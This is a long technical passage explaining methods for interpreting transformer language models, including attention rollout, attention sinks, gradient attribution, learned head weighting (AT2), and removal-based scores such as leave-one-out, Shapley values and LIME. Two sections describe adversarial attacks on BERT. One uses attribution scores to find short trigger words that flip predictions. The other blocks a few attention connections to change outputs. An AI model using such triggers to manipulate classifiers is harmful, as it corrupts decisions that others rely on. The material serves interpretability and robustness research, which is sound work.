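At the last layer, rollout and flow agree with the removal scores far better than the raw weights do. Above the third layer, the raw weights are nearly uniform, which fits the idea that all the positions contain similar information by then. But the first layer's raw weights do almost as well as the full rollout (0.69 against 0.71), so on this task a reader could have used them and skipped the multiplication.

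The gain also nearly disappeared on a more realistic model. Abnar and Zuidema took DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained it on sentences from film reviews, and compared the last-layer scores with gradient scores on 100 sentences. The average correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. In the small model, the correlations with gradient scores had been 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61, so the switch from removal to gradient scores can't explain the drop.

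Rollout makes strong simplifying assumptions. It fixes the share of the residual connection at one half and ignores the rest of each layer's computation, including a further network that transforms every position after attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention would spread information, not of what happens to the representations. Rollout also ignores which label it is supposed to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image models. A film review would therefore get the same heat map for "positive" as for "negative".

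Models that generate text raise a further difficulty. A causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself. In the multiplication, any weight that reaches the first token stays there. If every other position sent just 10% of its weight to the first token in each layer, the first token's share after 32 layers would be 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can see. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model anyway and tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which changes the attention to each token and watches the output. (Average precision compares the scores with labelled right answers, so it is closer to a test of plausibility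 than of faithfulness.)

### Weighting by the length of the vector

Averaging and rollout both take the weights at face value. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, went back to what a head actually adds up. Before the sum, each head transforms the representation xⱼ at every position into a new vector f(xⱼ), so its output at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

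The contribution of position j is the whole product aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), and Kobayashi and colleagues propose using the length of this product as its score. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.1 and a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 2.0. The contributions have lengths of

0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6

The second position contributes far more despite its smaller weight, as the pronouns did in Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers without recurrent networks.

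In BERT, the difference matters most for the tokens that get the most attention. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 excerpts from Wikipedia and found, as others had, that it puts very large weights on punctuation and on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. But the vectors for these tokens tend to be short where the weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words. Once they multiplied the two, the separator contributed little. This explains why Clark and colleagues (2019) found that changing the size of the weights on separators hardly affects BERT's predictions.

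The vector lengths also reflect word frequency, which the attention weights barely do. Common words tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. If BERT reduces the influence of common words such as "the", it does so through the vectors, so a heat map of its attention weights would not show it.

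Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two contributions of length 0.6 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector may point in a direction that makes no difference to the predicted label. The method also describes one layer at a time, so it doesn't solve the problem that positions no longer stand for one word.

### Attention sinks

Large generative models also put heavy weights on tokens that contribute little. Researchers call a position an attention sink if it attracts a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. It is usually the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to this marker. An average over heads and layers would then give all the words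 of the prompt combined only about a fifth of the attention.

Sinks exist partly because the weights in each row must add up to 1, so a head always has to put its weight somewhere, even on texts where it has nothing useful to add. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which concerns models that fill in a text in several places at once, gives the relevant bound:

length of output ≤ Σⱼ aⱼ × length of vⱼ

where vⱼ is the vector that the head takes from position j. With a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 and the remaining 0.2 on vectors of length 1, the output has a length of at most 0.28. Because of the residual connection, a small output leaves the representation almost as it was. A sink therefore works roughly as an off switch.

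Barbero and colleagues show this in a head from the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head concentrates its weight on that token, whose vector is the longest in the example. Otherwise it puts its weight on the beginning marker, whose vector is the shortest. The first token suits this role because of the causal mask. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later position can attend to the first token, but attention never adds information from other tokens to the first token's representation.

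Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, checked the vector lengths in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. The sink's vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as the median vector in the same head.

In a long prompt, weighting by length may not stop the sink from dominating the heat map. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.2, and the other 0.2 of the weight is spread evenly over 100 words with vectors of length 1. The sink contributes 0.16 and each word 0.002. The sink would still have by far the darkest shade, although the words together contribute slightly more. Mudarisov and colleagues sorted heads by which position most often makes the largest contribution, and in some of the models the most common type was heads where that position is the sink.

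A user also cannot ignore the sink as an empty placeholder. In all five models, its vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens, so it is not just an ordinary vector shrunk to near zero. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that, in models that handle both images and text, the sink encodes information about the whole input and affects what the model generates.

The sink also affects how the other tokens interact. Barbero and colleagues replaced a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best", and measured how far the change spread through the representations. It spread much further when they removed the beginning marker, because the attention shifted from it to other tokens. They argue that sinks prevent deep models from mixing tokens so much that their representations become indistinguishable. A removal score for the first token could therefore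 be large even though its own vector adds little to any attention-weighted sum.

### Scoring connections by gradients, and an attack built on the scores

The methods so far use only what the model computes on its way to an output. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, added information about how the output responds to each weight. They imagine turning up all the attention weights in a layer gradually from zero to their actual values. The score of a connection between two positions is its weight multiplied by the average gradient along the way:

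score = a × ∫₀¹ ∂F(tA)/∂a dt

Here A is the full set of weights in the layer, a is one of them, F is the output as a function of the weights, and t runs from 0 (no attention) to 1 (normal attention). In practice, Hao and colleagues add up the gradients at 20 points.

Averaging the gradient matters when the output doesn't change linearly with the attention weight. Suppose the output is a², where a is the weight, and the actual weight is 0.8. Raising the weight from zero to 0.8 changes the output by 0.64. The gradient at 0.8 is 1.6, and multiplying it by the weight gives 1.28, twice the real change. The average gradient between zero and 0.8 is 0.8, and multiplying that by the weight gives the correct 0.64. For the same reason, the scores of all the connections in a layer add up to the difference between the output with normal attention and the output with that layer's attention weights set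 to zero.

This makes the scores easier to interpret than raw weights, because they have signs and add up to a definite quantity. But their starting point is artificial, because a softmax never produces a row of zeros. The model was therefore never trained with attention switched off, and its behaviour near the start of the path may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Each score also applies only to a pair of positions within one layer, so Hao and colleagues link the highest-scoring connections across layers into a tree to explain the whole prediction.

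In one BERT example, a pair of sentences that the model judged contradictory, the separator had large weights but small scores. The highest scores went to connections between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other. That looks sensible, but it is a judgement of plausibility. As a test of faithfulness, Hao and colleagues removed whole heads. Removing the two heads with the highest scores in each layer lowered accuracy drastically, while removing heads according to their average attention weight had a smaller effect. (If "average" here means the plain mean, this comparison is a weak one. Every row of weights adds up to 1, so on a given text all heads have the same mean.)

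They then used the scores to attack the model. From 3,000 texts, they extracted the few tokens with the strongest connections and inserted them into other texts at the same relative positions. One such trigger, the words "floods", "ice", "Iowa" and "Florida", came from a sentence pair labeled "contradiction", and inserting it changed other predictions to "contradiction". The table shows BERT's accuracy for each label without a trigger and with the most effective one.

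| Task and correct label | No trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI): contradiction | 84.94% | 34.17% |
| Inference (MNLI): entailment | 82.87% | 0.80% |
| Inference (MNLI): neutral | 82.00% | 34.77% |
| Sentiment (SST-2): positive | 92.79% | 54.95% |
| Sentiment (SST-2): negative | 91.82% | 72.20% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC): same meaning | 90.32% | 29.39% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC): different meaning | 72.87% | 51.94% |
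| Inference (RTE): entailment | 72.60% | 9.59% |
| Inference (RTE): no entailment | 65.65% | 59.54% |

The trigger that caused the fall to 0.80% was only two words, "with" and "math". If a method picks a few tokens from one text and those tokens flip predictions for hundreds of others, it has found something that strongly affects the model's output.

The attack does not require the altered text to keep its meaning, so some of the changed predictions may be correct. For MNLI, Hao and colleagues write in their results that they added "with" and "math" to the second text of each pair, although their introduction refers to the first. If they added the words to the second text, the first may in fact no longer entail it, because the first does not mention math. Hao and colleagues kept obviously emotional words out of the sentiment triggers, but the most effective trigger for positive reviews included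 "nowhere", and others included "nothing" and "not".

The attack also lacks a control. Hao and colleagues compare the triggers only with unaltered texts, not with random words or words that had large raw attention weights. The drop therefore shows that BERT is fragile, but not how much the scores contributed to it. Entailment was by far the easiest label to break, which Hao and colleagues attribute to models relying heavily on matching words between the two texts. Many words would disturb such a match if inserted, so the scores may not explain the attack's success on this label.

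### Changing the weights in a working transformer

Jain and Wallace looked for large changes to the attention weights that left the output unchanged. Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, instead looked for small changes that flip BERT-base's prediction. Their method blocks 1% of the connections in a head's table of weights, or 2 of the 225 connections for a text of 15 tokens. It ranks the layers and heads by how much the output changes without them, chooses the connections with the largest gradients, and goes through the heads until the prediction changes.

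| Task | Accuracy before | Correct predictions flipped, chosen connections | Correct predictions flipped, random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about dialogues (DREAM) | 64.7% | 98.9% | 61.7% |
| Choosing the likeliest ending (HellaSwag) | 39.6% | 99.9% | 88.4% |
| Logical reasoning (ReClor) | 51.8% | 100% | 77.9% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.9% | 27.4% | 0.6% |

These figures show that attention in transformers affects predictions. They are weaker evidence about which connections matter, because random blocking also flipped most predictions on the first three tasks. BERT was also not very good at those tasks. On HellaSwag it was right 39.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four endings, so many of its correct answers must have been narrow choices that any disturbance could change. The search also gets many attempts per text.

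Liong and colleagues explain the contrast with SST-2 differently. They think a sentiment classifier can often rely on a few local keywords, while the other tasks need attention to connect distant parts of a text. Both explanations fit the data. Comparing only predictions of equal confidence would help distinguish between them.

The sentiment results are the most informative, because random blocking had almost no effect while blocking by gradient flipped over a quarter of the predictions. In one case, the classifier labelled "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience" negative until the method blocked the connection between "a" and "emotional" in one head of the second layer. A word-by-word heat map cannot show that a prediction depends on a connection like this.

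Liong and colleagues also compared ways to choose the connections on ReClor. Choosing them by gradient took 7.3 attempts on average and choosing them by attention weight took 22.8, and both methods flipped every correct prediction. Choosing them at random took 47.4 attempts and flipped only 77.6%. Attention weights therefore worked better than random choice but worse than gradients, as Serrano and Smith also found for classifiers with one or two attention layers.

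Liong and colleagues tested only models that, like BERT, don't generate text. In the July preprint *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested four small generative models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1B and 3B versions of LLaMA 3.2. They wanted to know whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information along a text, and whether more attention to these function tokens would make it better at this. They added a constant of up to 2.0 to the raw attention scores of all function tokens, in every head and layer, before the softmax.

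At the highest setting, the average attention on function tokens five positions back rose by 16% to 24%. The outcomes did not follow:

| Model | Runs | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement at any distance |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement at any distance |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.82 points better at short distances, up to 1.53 points worse at long ones, about zero overall |
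| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.03 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely describes a model's processing without driving it, and that function tokens matter because of what their representations contain. They support this with a separate experiment in which inserting new commas at approximate clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions about a quarter as much as inserting random words. (The random words also went to random places, so the position may explain part of the difference.)

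The evidence is too weak for such a general conclusion. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift in attention only five tokens back, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They describe their finding of harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B as preliminary. It is also unclear what the points in the table measure. The formula for "degradation" in their methods describes how attention falls off with distance, and if they used the same quantity in the table, the experiment provides little evidence about the models' predictions.

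In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya gave the models four facts with invented names and checked whether the models ranked the right name above the other three. With 80 tokens between the fact and the question, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. They say this is the opposite of what one would predict from the attention weights. But by their figures, attention at that distance had fallen by 89.7% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and by 81.7% in OPT-1.3B, so the model whose attention fell less was also more accurate.

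The results within each model are stronger evidence. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B's success rate rose from 36.0% to 84.0% even though its attention fell. The facts were also further apart at longer distances, which may have made them easier to distinguish. The experiment shows that average attention is a poor guide to what a model can retrieve, but it doesn't show whether the attention of particular heads would be a better one.

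### Learning which heads to use

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, studied which heads are useful for explaining a model's output. In one example, the model Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of an American football game and generates a statement that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 puts large weights on "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals. Two other heads put large weights on apparently unrelated parts of the report. Averaging the weights over all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

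Their method, AT2, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The score of a source s, which can be a token or a sentence, is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × (average attention from the generated text to s in head h)

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers. The coefficients θₕ are the only thing AT2 has to learn. To train them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeatedly remove a random half or so of the sources from a prompt, by blocking all attention to them, and record the probability that the model would still generate the same text. They then adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources correlate as closely as possible with the logit version of that probability. A head whose weights help to predict the effect of removals gets a large coefficient, and a head that mostly attends to a sink can get one near zero.

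AT2 supplies the rule that attention weights need before anyone can check them for agreement as Madsen and colleagues define it. Its training rewards correlation, which is a looser form of agreement than their definition requires, so the scores can rank the removals correctly and still give the wrong size for every change.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, so its sources include parts of that reasoning. They measured how far the probability of the generated text fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. Using 400 examples from each dataset, they compared AT2 with the plain average, with gradient scores, and with a method that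 fits separate scores for each example, using 32 to 256 removals per example.

AT2 did better than the plain average and the gradient scores throughout. It did about as well as the example-by-example method with a substantial number of removals, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average was poor. It also worked about equally well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from general instructions instead of the task at hand, so the coefficients seem to reflect the model more than the training examples. The large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers for Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly for the other two models.

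AT2 does almost all of its computation during training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new text takes less than half the time of one run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Methods that remove sources afresh for each text need at least 32 runs per text for similar quality. Leaving aside each method's other computation, AT2 takes less in total after roughly 2,000 texts.

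Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve answers on HotpotQA, where two of the passages in a prompt contain the answer and the rest are distractions. They kept only the passages with the highest scores and asked the model the question again. The answers improved more than when they chose the passages by plain average attention or by 32 removals per example.

These results counter part of the case against attention as an explanation of transformers. The weights of individual heads contain enough information to predict, on average and for models of this size, which sources would affect the output if removed. However, AT2 learned its coefficients from removals, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues also evaluated it on removals, mostly with large parts of the prompt blocked at once. If a model behaves strangely when half its prompt is blocked, AT2 will have learned to predict that behaviour.

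## Scoring a word by removing it

AT2 uses removals only to learn which attention heads are informative. The removals can also serve as scores by themselves, and then the explanation needs nothing from inside the model. Let f(y | x) be the probability that a classifier gives to label y for the text x, and let ŷ be the label it predicts. The leave-one-out score of the word at position i is

score(i) = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x without word i)

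Suppose a classifier gives "This movie is great. I love it." a probability of 0.98 for "positive", and 0.90 after someone deletes "great". The word's score is the difference, 0.08. A negative score means the model was more confident without the word. Scoring all n words takes n + 1 runs of the model.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues write the score this way and credit the method to *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016). *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) traces the idea further back, to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008).

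Li and colleagues used a slightly different measure. Let L be the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and L′ the same quantity without the word. A word's importance is the average, over all the test texts that contain it, of

(L′ − L) / L

(Their printed formula has the opposite sign, but the scores they report fit this version.) On sentences from film reviews, "masterpiece" scored 104 for a bidirectional LSTM and 3.3 for a plain recurrent network. Li and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the LSTM is more sensitive to sentiment words. But dividing by L exaggerates the differences. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.35, the score is about 104. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.35, the score is about 1, although the drop in probability is more than a third as large. The LSTM may have scored higher partly because it was more confident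 to begin with.

Because this measure uses the correct label rather than the predicted one, a negative score marks a word that pushes the network away from the correct answer. The lowest score, −0.90, was for "revelatory" in the negative sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which the network handled much better without that word.

### What to put in the gap

"Without word i" can mean deleting the word, replacing it with a special token for a hidden or unknown word, or trying other words that would fit there and averaging the results. The score measures something different in each case.

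| How to remove "great" | What the model receives | What the score compares with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The film was." | The output for a shorter text |
| Mask or unknown token | "The film was", followed by a token for a missing word | The output when some word is there but hidden |
| Averaging | "The film was good", "The film was bad" and so on | The output for a typical word in that place |

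Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed the averaging method. They use BERT to estimate how likely each word w is to appear in the gap, and define

f(ŷ | x without word i) = Σ_w p(w | the other words) × f(ŷ | x with w at position i)

Suppose a classifier outputs 0.95 for "positive" on "The film was great" and 0.60 on "The film was", so that "great" scores 0.35 by deletion. Suppose also that BERT assigns the gap a probability of 0.5 for "good", 0.2 for "great", 0.2 for "bad" and 0.1 for "long", and that the classifier outputs 0.93, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.45 with these words filled in. The weighted average of these outputs is 0.71, so "great" scores 0.24 by replacement. Both scores are valid, but the second is lower because BERT assigns most of the probability to words that are also positive.

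The same averaging can give a word a score near zero even if the classifier depends on it completely. This happens when BERT is almost certain of the word from its context, as it probably is of "up" in "I give it two thumbs up".

Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid a different error. One of their classifiers gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 for "positive". Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, so the comma appeared to matter a lot. Across 500 explanations, words that human annotators had marked as neutral had a mean score of 0.175 with the padding token and 0.053 with averaging (on a logarithmic scale). The lower scores make the heat maps look more sensible, but they are evidence of greater faithfulness only if the classifier really does ignore neutral words.

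Averaging is also slow, because the classifier must run once for each of the more than 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary. Kim and colleagues skip words with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, sample likely replacements instead.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways to remove words. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell for BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They attribute any difference between methods to how strange the altered text was to the model, since every method removed the same tokens. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or blocked all attention to their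 positions. For RoBERTa on film-review sentences, deleting the tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method. For BERT, setting the tokens' representations to zero was up to 10.5 points worse. Averaging was regularly more than 10 points worse, although it is meant to keep the text natural.

That last result may understate how well averaging works. When half the words are missing, BERT's fluent replacements can easily change the meaning, and a classifier that follows the new meaning will no longer predict the original label. Kim and colleagues replaced at most 20% of the tokens in their own tests, because BERT learned to fill gaps in mostly complete texts.

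### When two words do the same job

In many texts, no single word decides the prediction. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, computed leave-one-out scores for two generative models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they asked to judge the sentiment of short texts. They put the word "REDACTED" in brackets where the removed word had been, to preserve the grammar. Redacting the highest-scoring word changed the answer in 34.2% of 1,000 texts for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger. With only two possible answers, no other single word could have changed the rest, because the highest-scoring word is by definition the one that lowers the probability most. (The words that the models themselves named as most important did worse, at 12.4% and 13.4%.)

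One reason is redundancy. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" if a review contains "superb" or "moving", and "negative" otherwise. For "a superb and moving film", removing either word doesn't change the answer because the other is still there. Every word scores zero, so the heat map is blank even though the prediction depends entirely on these two words. A second classifier, for comparison, answers "positive" only if both words are present. In the outputs below, 1 means "positive" and 0 means "negative".

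| | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Output with "superb" only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with "moving" only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the second classifier, the two scores add up to 2, twice as much as the output can change.

One solution is to remove words in groups. Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, which for the first classifier is "superb" and "moving" together. The number of possible sets doubles with every extra word, so they trained a second network to choose which words to remove, and rewarded it for changing the label with few removals. (Word-substitution attacks also search for a few decisive words, and many of them start from removal scores.)

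Another solution is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It starts from an empty text, adds the words back one at a time, and gives each word credit for the change in output when it arrives. Because the credit depends on the order, the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. For the first classifier, "superb" gets 1 if it arrives before "moving" and 0 if it arrives after, so its average is 0.5. In general, if v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present,

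value(i) = average over all orders of [v(words before i, plus i) − v(words before i)]

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty one. *TracLLM* (2025), which concerns passages in long prompts, proves that a responsible passage gets a positive Shapley value whether any one of the responsible passages is enough to produce the output or all of them are needed. Leave-one-out guarantees this only when all of them are needed.

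The table also shows that averaging can hide a difference between classifiers. The Shapley values are the same for both, although only one would keep its answer without "superb". Users need the leave-one-out score to find out what happens if a particular word is missing, and something like the Shapley value to divide the credit among words.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of words, which is 128 subsets for a 7-word text and more than a million for a 20-word text. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates the values from a sample of these subsets. Generative models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same subset can produce different outputs. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the guarantees behind Shapley values can then fail.

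LIME also uses many partial deletions, but fits a straight-line formula to them. It removes random groups of words, records the output each time, and finds the weights that best fit

output ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is not. The weight wᵢ is the word's score. LIME usually counts a sample for more if it is closer to the full text. If all four rows of outputs for the first classifier count equally, the best fit gives each word 0.5. If the text with neither word counts only a tenth as much as the others, the weights fall to about 0.15, and as its influence approaches zero they approach the leave-one-out score of zero. The score therefore depends on how much LIME emphasises small changes, a setting that heat maps rarely show. The fit itself is also imperfect. With equal counting, the formula predicts an output of 1.25 for the full text.

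*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, as combinations of three choices: how to remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour to explain, and how to summarise the effects. Two sets of SHAP scores for the same text and model can therefore differ only because one researcher deleted words and the other masked them.

### Missing words and broken sentences

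All of these methods run the model on out-of-distribution inputs, texts unlike those it was trained on. Madsen and colleagues raised this as a validity problem. Hase and colleagues credit Hooker and colleagues with the most concrete version of the concern, that it is hard to tell whether a drop comes from the missing word or from the broken sentence.

Hase and colleagues do not think this is quite the right objection. They argue that, for a single finished model, replacing the word undoubtedly caused the drop. Asking what the model would have done if such texts had been normal means asking about a different model, trained differently. Their objection is that readers misunderstand the score. People expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the output for an unfamiliar input also depends on things like the random values that training started from.

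Their example is a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which the classifier never saw in this training. The word's score is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the word and for the mask. If the classifier gives "great" 0.95 and the mask 0.90, "great" scores 0.05. If it gives the mask 0.30 instead, "great" scores 0.65. Two classifiers could have learned the same thing about "great" and still give it these two scores.

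A removal score measures the causal effect of one particular change to one text on one model's output. It does not show how the model used the word when the text was complete. The model may have used a word that scores zero but had a substitute for it, and a word may score high only because removing it left an odd gap. The score also does not carry over to other ways of removing the word, or to removing it along with other words.

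Hase and colleagues propose making the altered texts familiar to the model by including such texts in its training. For every training text, they add a copy with a random 50% to 95% of its tokens missing and the same label. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. On texts with missing tokens, it rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the ways of removing words almost disappeared.

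Training of this kind would help to meet the validity condition, at least for the type of removal it covers. But a developer has to do it before releasing the classifier, because scores from a copy retrained later explain the copy rather than the released classifier. The problem also affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two measures that use removal to grade other explanations.

### Removing the least important words first

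Feng and colleagues instead removed the words with the lowest scores, reasoning that if low scores mark unimportant words, the important ones should remain. Their procedure, input reduction, removes the lowest-scoring word, rescores the shorter text, and repeats as long as the prediction stays the same. To save time, they estimated the scores from gradients, and they report that this led to the same removals as exact leave-one-out scores. They also kept several candidate texts at each step to find the shortest possible result.

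They tried this on questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), questions about an image (VQA), and natural language inference (SNLI). They shortened only the question, or the second sentence in SNLI, and left the paragraph, image or first sentence intact. The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 2.30 on VQA and 1.50 on SNLI.

In one case, the question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model found the right answer in the paragraph with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was cut to the single word "did". Across all examples, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

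Feng and colleagues then tested people on the shortened examples. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model had got right and asked one group to answer the originals and another to answer the shortened versions. The last column of the table shows the results when they repeated the experiment after retraining the models, as described below. The figures are percentages, or F1 scores out of 100 for SQuAD.

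| Task | People, original text | People, remainder | People, remainder after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| SNLI: entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI: neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI: contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |

Before retraining, people also had almost no preference between these remainders and random selections of the same number of words.

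Feng and colleagues mostly blame the models rather than the scores. In one example, a model was asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" about a paragraph that gives both teams' practice grounds. "Broncos" had the lowest score, so it was removed first, leaving no way to tell which team the question meant. The model's answer and confidence hardly changed. The low score was right because the model was not using the word, and a heat map with "Broncos" unshaded would have exposed this flaw.

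The later steps are harder to interpret. In another question, removing one supposedly unimportant word took "advertisement" from the highest leave-one-out score at the second step to the lowest at the third. Each score applies only to the text at that step, so the words left after a chain of removals may never have scored highly in the full text.

Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence to ordinary training, which never teaches a model to be unsure about nonsense. When they gave shortened SNLI texts to a network with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, so chance features of one network can't be the whole explanation. Both networks had probably picked up the same regularities in the data. Earlier work had shown that a model can do SNLI fairly well without the first sentence.

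Their remedy is to train the model to be unsure about the remainders. They continue its training with the objective

maximise Σ log f(correct label | original text) + λ Σ H(f(· | remainder))

where H is the entropy, which is highest when the model gives every label the same probability, and λ sets how much this counts. Accuracy on complete texts hardly changed. The average remainder grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA and from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People did better with the new remainders except on neutral SNLI pairs, though still far worse than with the original questions on SQuAD and VQA. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect.

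Hase and colleagues train a model to give the original label when most of the words are missing, while Feng and colleagues train it to be less confident in that case. A word's removal score will tend to be larger under Feng and colleagues' training, even if both models treat complete texts alike.

### Removal scores for generated text

A generative model has no short list of labels, so researchers score the response it has already written. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use the change in the logarithm of that response's probability when part of the prompt is missing:

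score(i) = log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt without part i)

One feeds the model the shortened prompt with the old response and reads off the probability of each token in that response, so the model does not have to write anything new. The parts removed are usually sentences or paragraphs, because a long prompt has too many words to remove one by one. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that companies that offer their models only through an online interface typically don't provide the probabilities this method requires.

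A prompt with 200 sentences needs 201 runs, and each run is longer than it would be for a short prompt. Doubling the number of sentences therefore roughly quadruples the work. Liu and colleagues combine several shortcuts:

- They store the results for the text before the removed part, which no removal can affect in a model that reads from left to right. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the computation about 1.6 times as fast.
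- They score whole paragraphs first, and then score sentences only in the best paragraphs. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- They compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family. The scores of an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and those of a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88.

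Together the shortcuts can make the computation more than 300 times as fast, so scoring a response takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. Liu and colleagues judged the shortcuts by how well they recovered the highest exact leave-one-out scores, so their results show that the approximation is good but don't show whether leave-one-out is faithful. The small models' success is also a little worrying. If a model with 1 billion parameters gives nearly the same scores as one with 70 billion, the scores may mostly show where the answer is in the text and reveal little about how the larger model works.

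Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer a method with a mathematical guarantee. They turn removal into a dial for each token, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and measure how the output responds when many dials turn slightly in random directions. From these measurements they estimate all the scores at once, and they compute the few that seem hardest to estimate exactly. To get every score to within an error proportional to ε, the method needs a number of runs proportional to

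√log(1/ε) / ε

For ε = 0.01 the expression is about 215, whatever the length of the prompt. The true number of runs is some multiple of this, and each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method of this general type can do substantially better.

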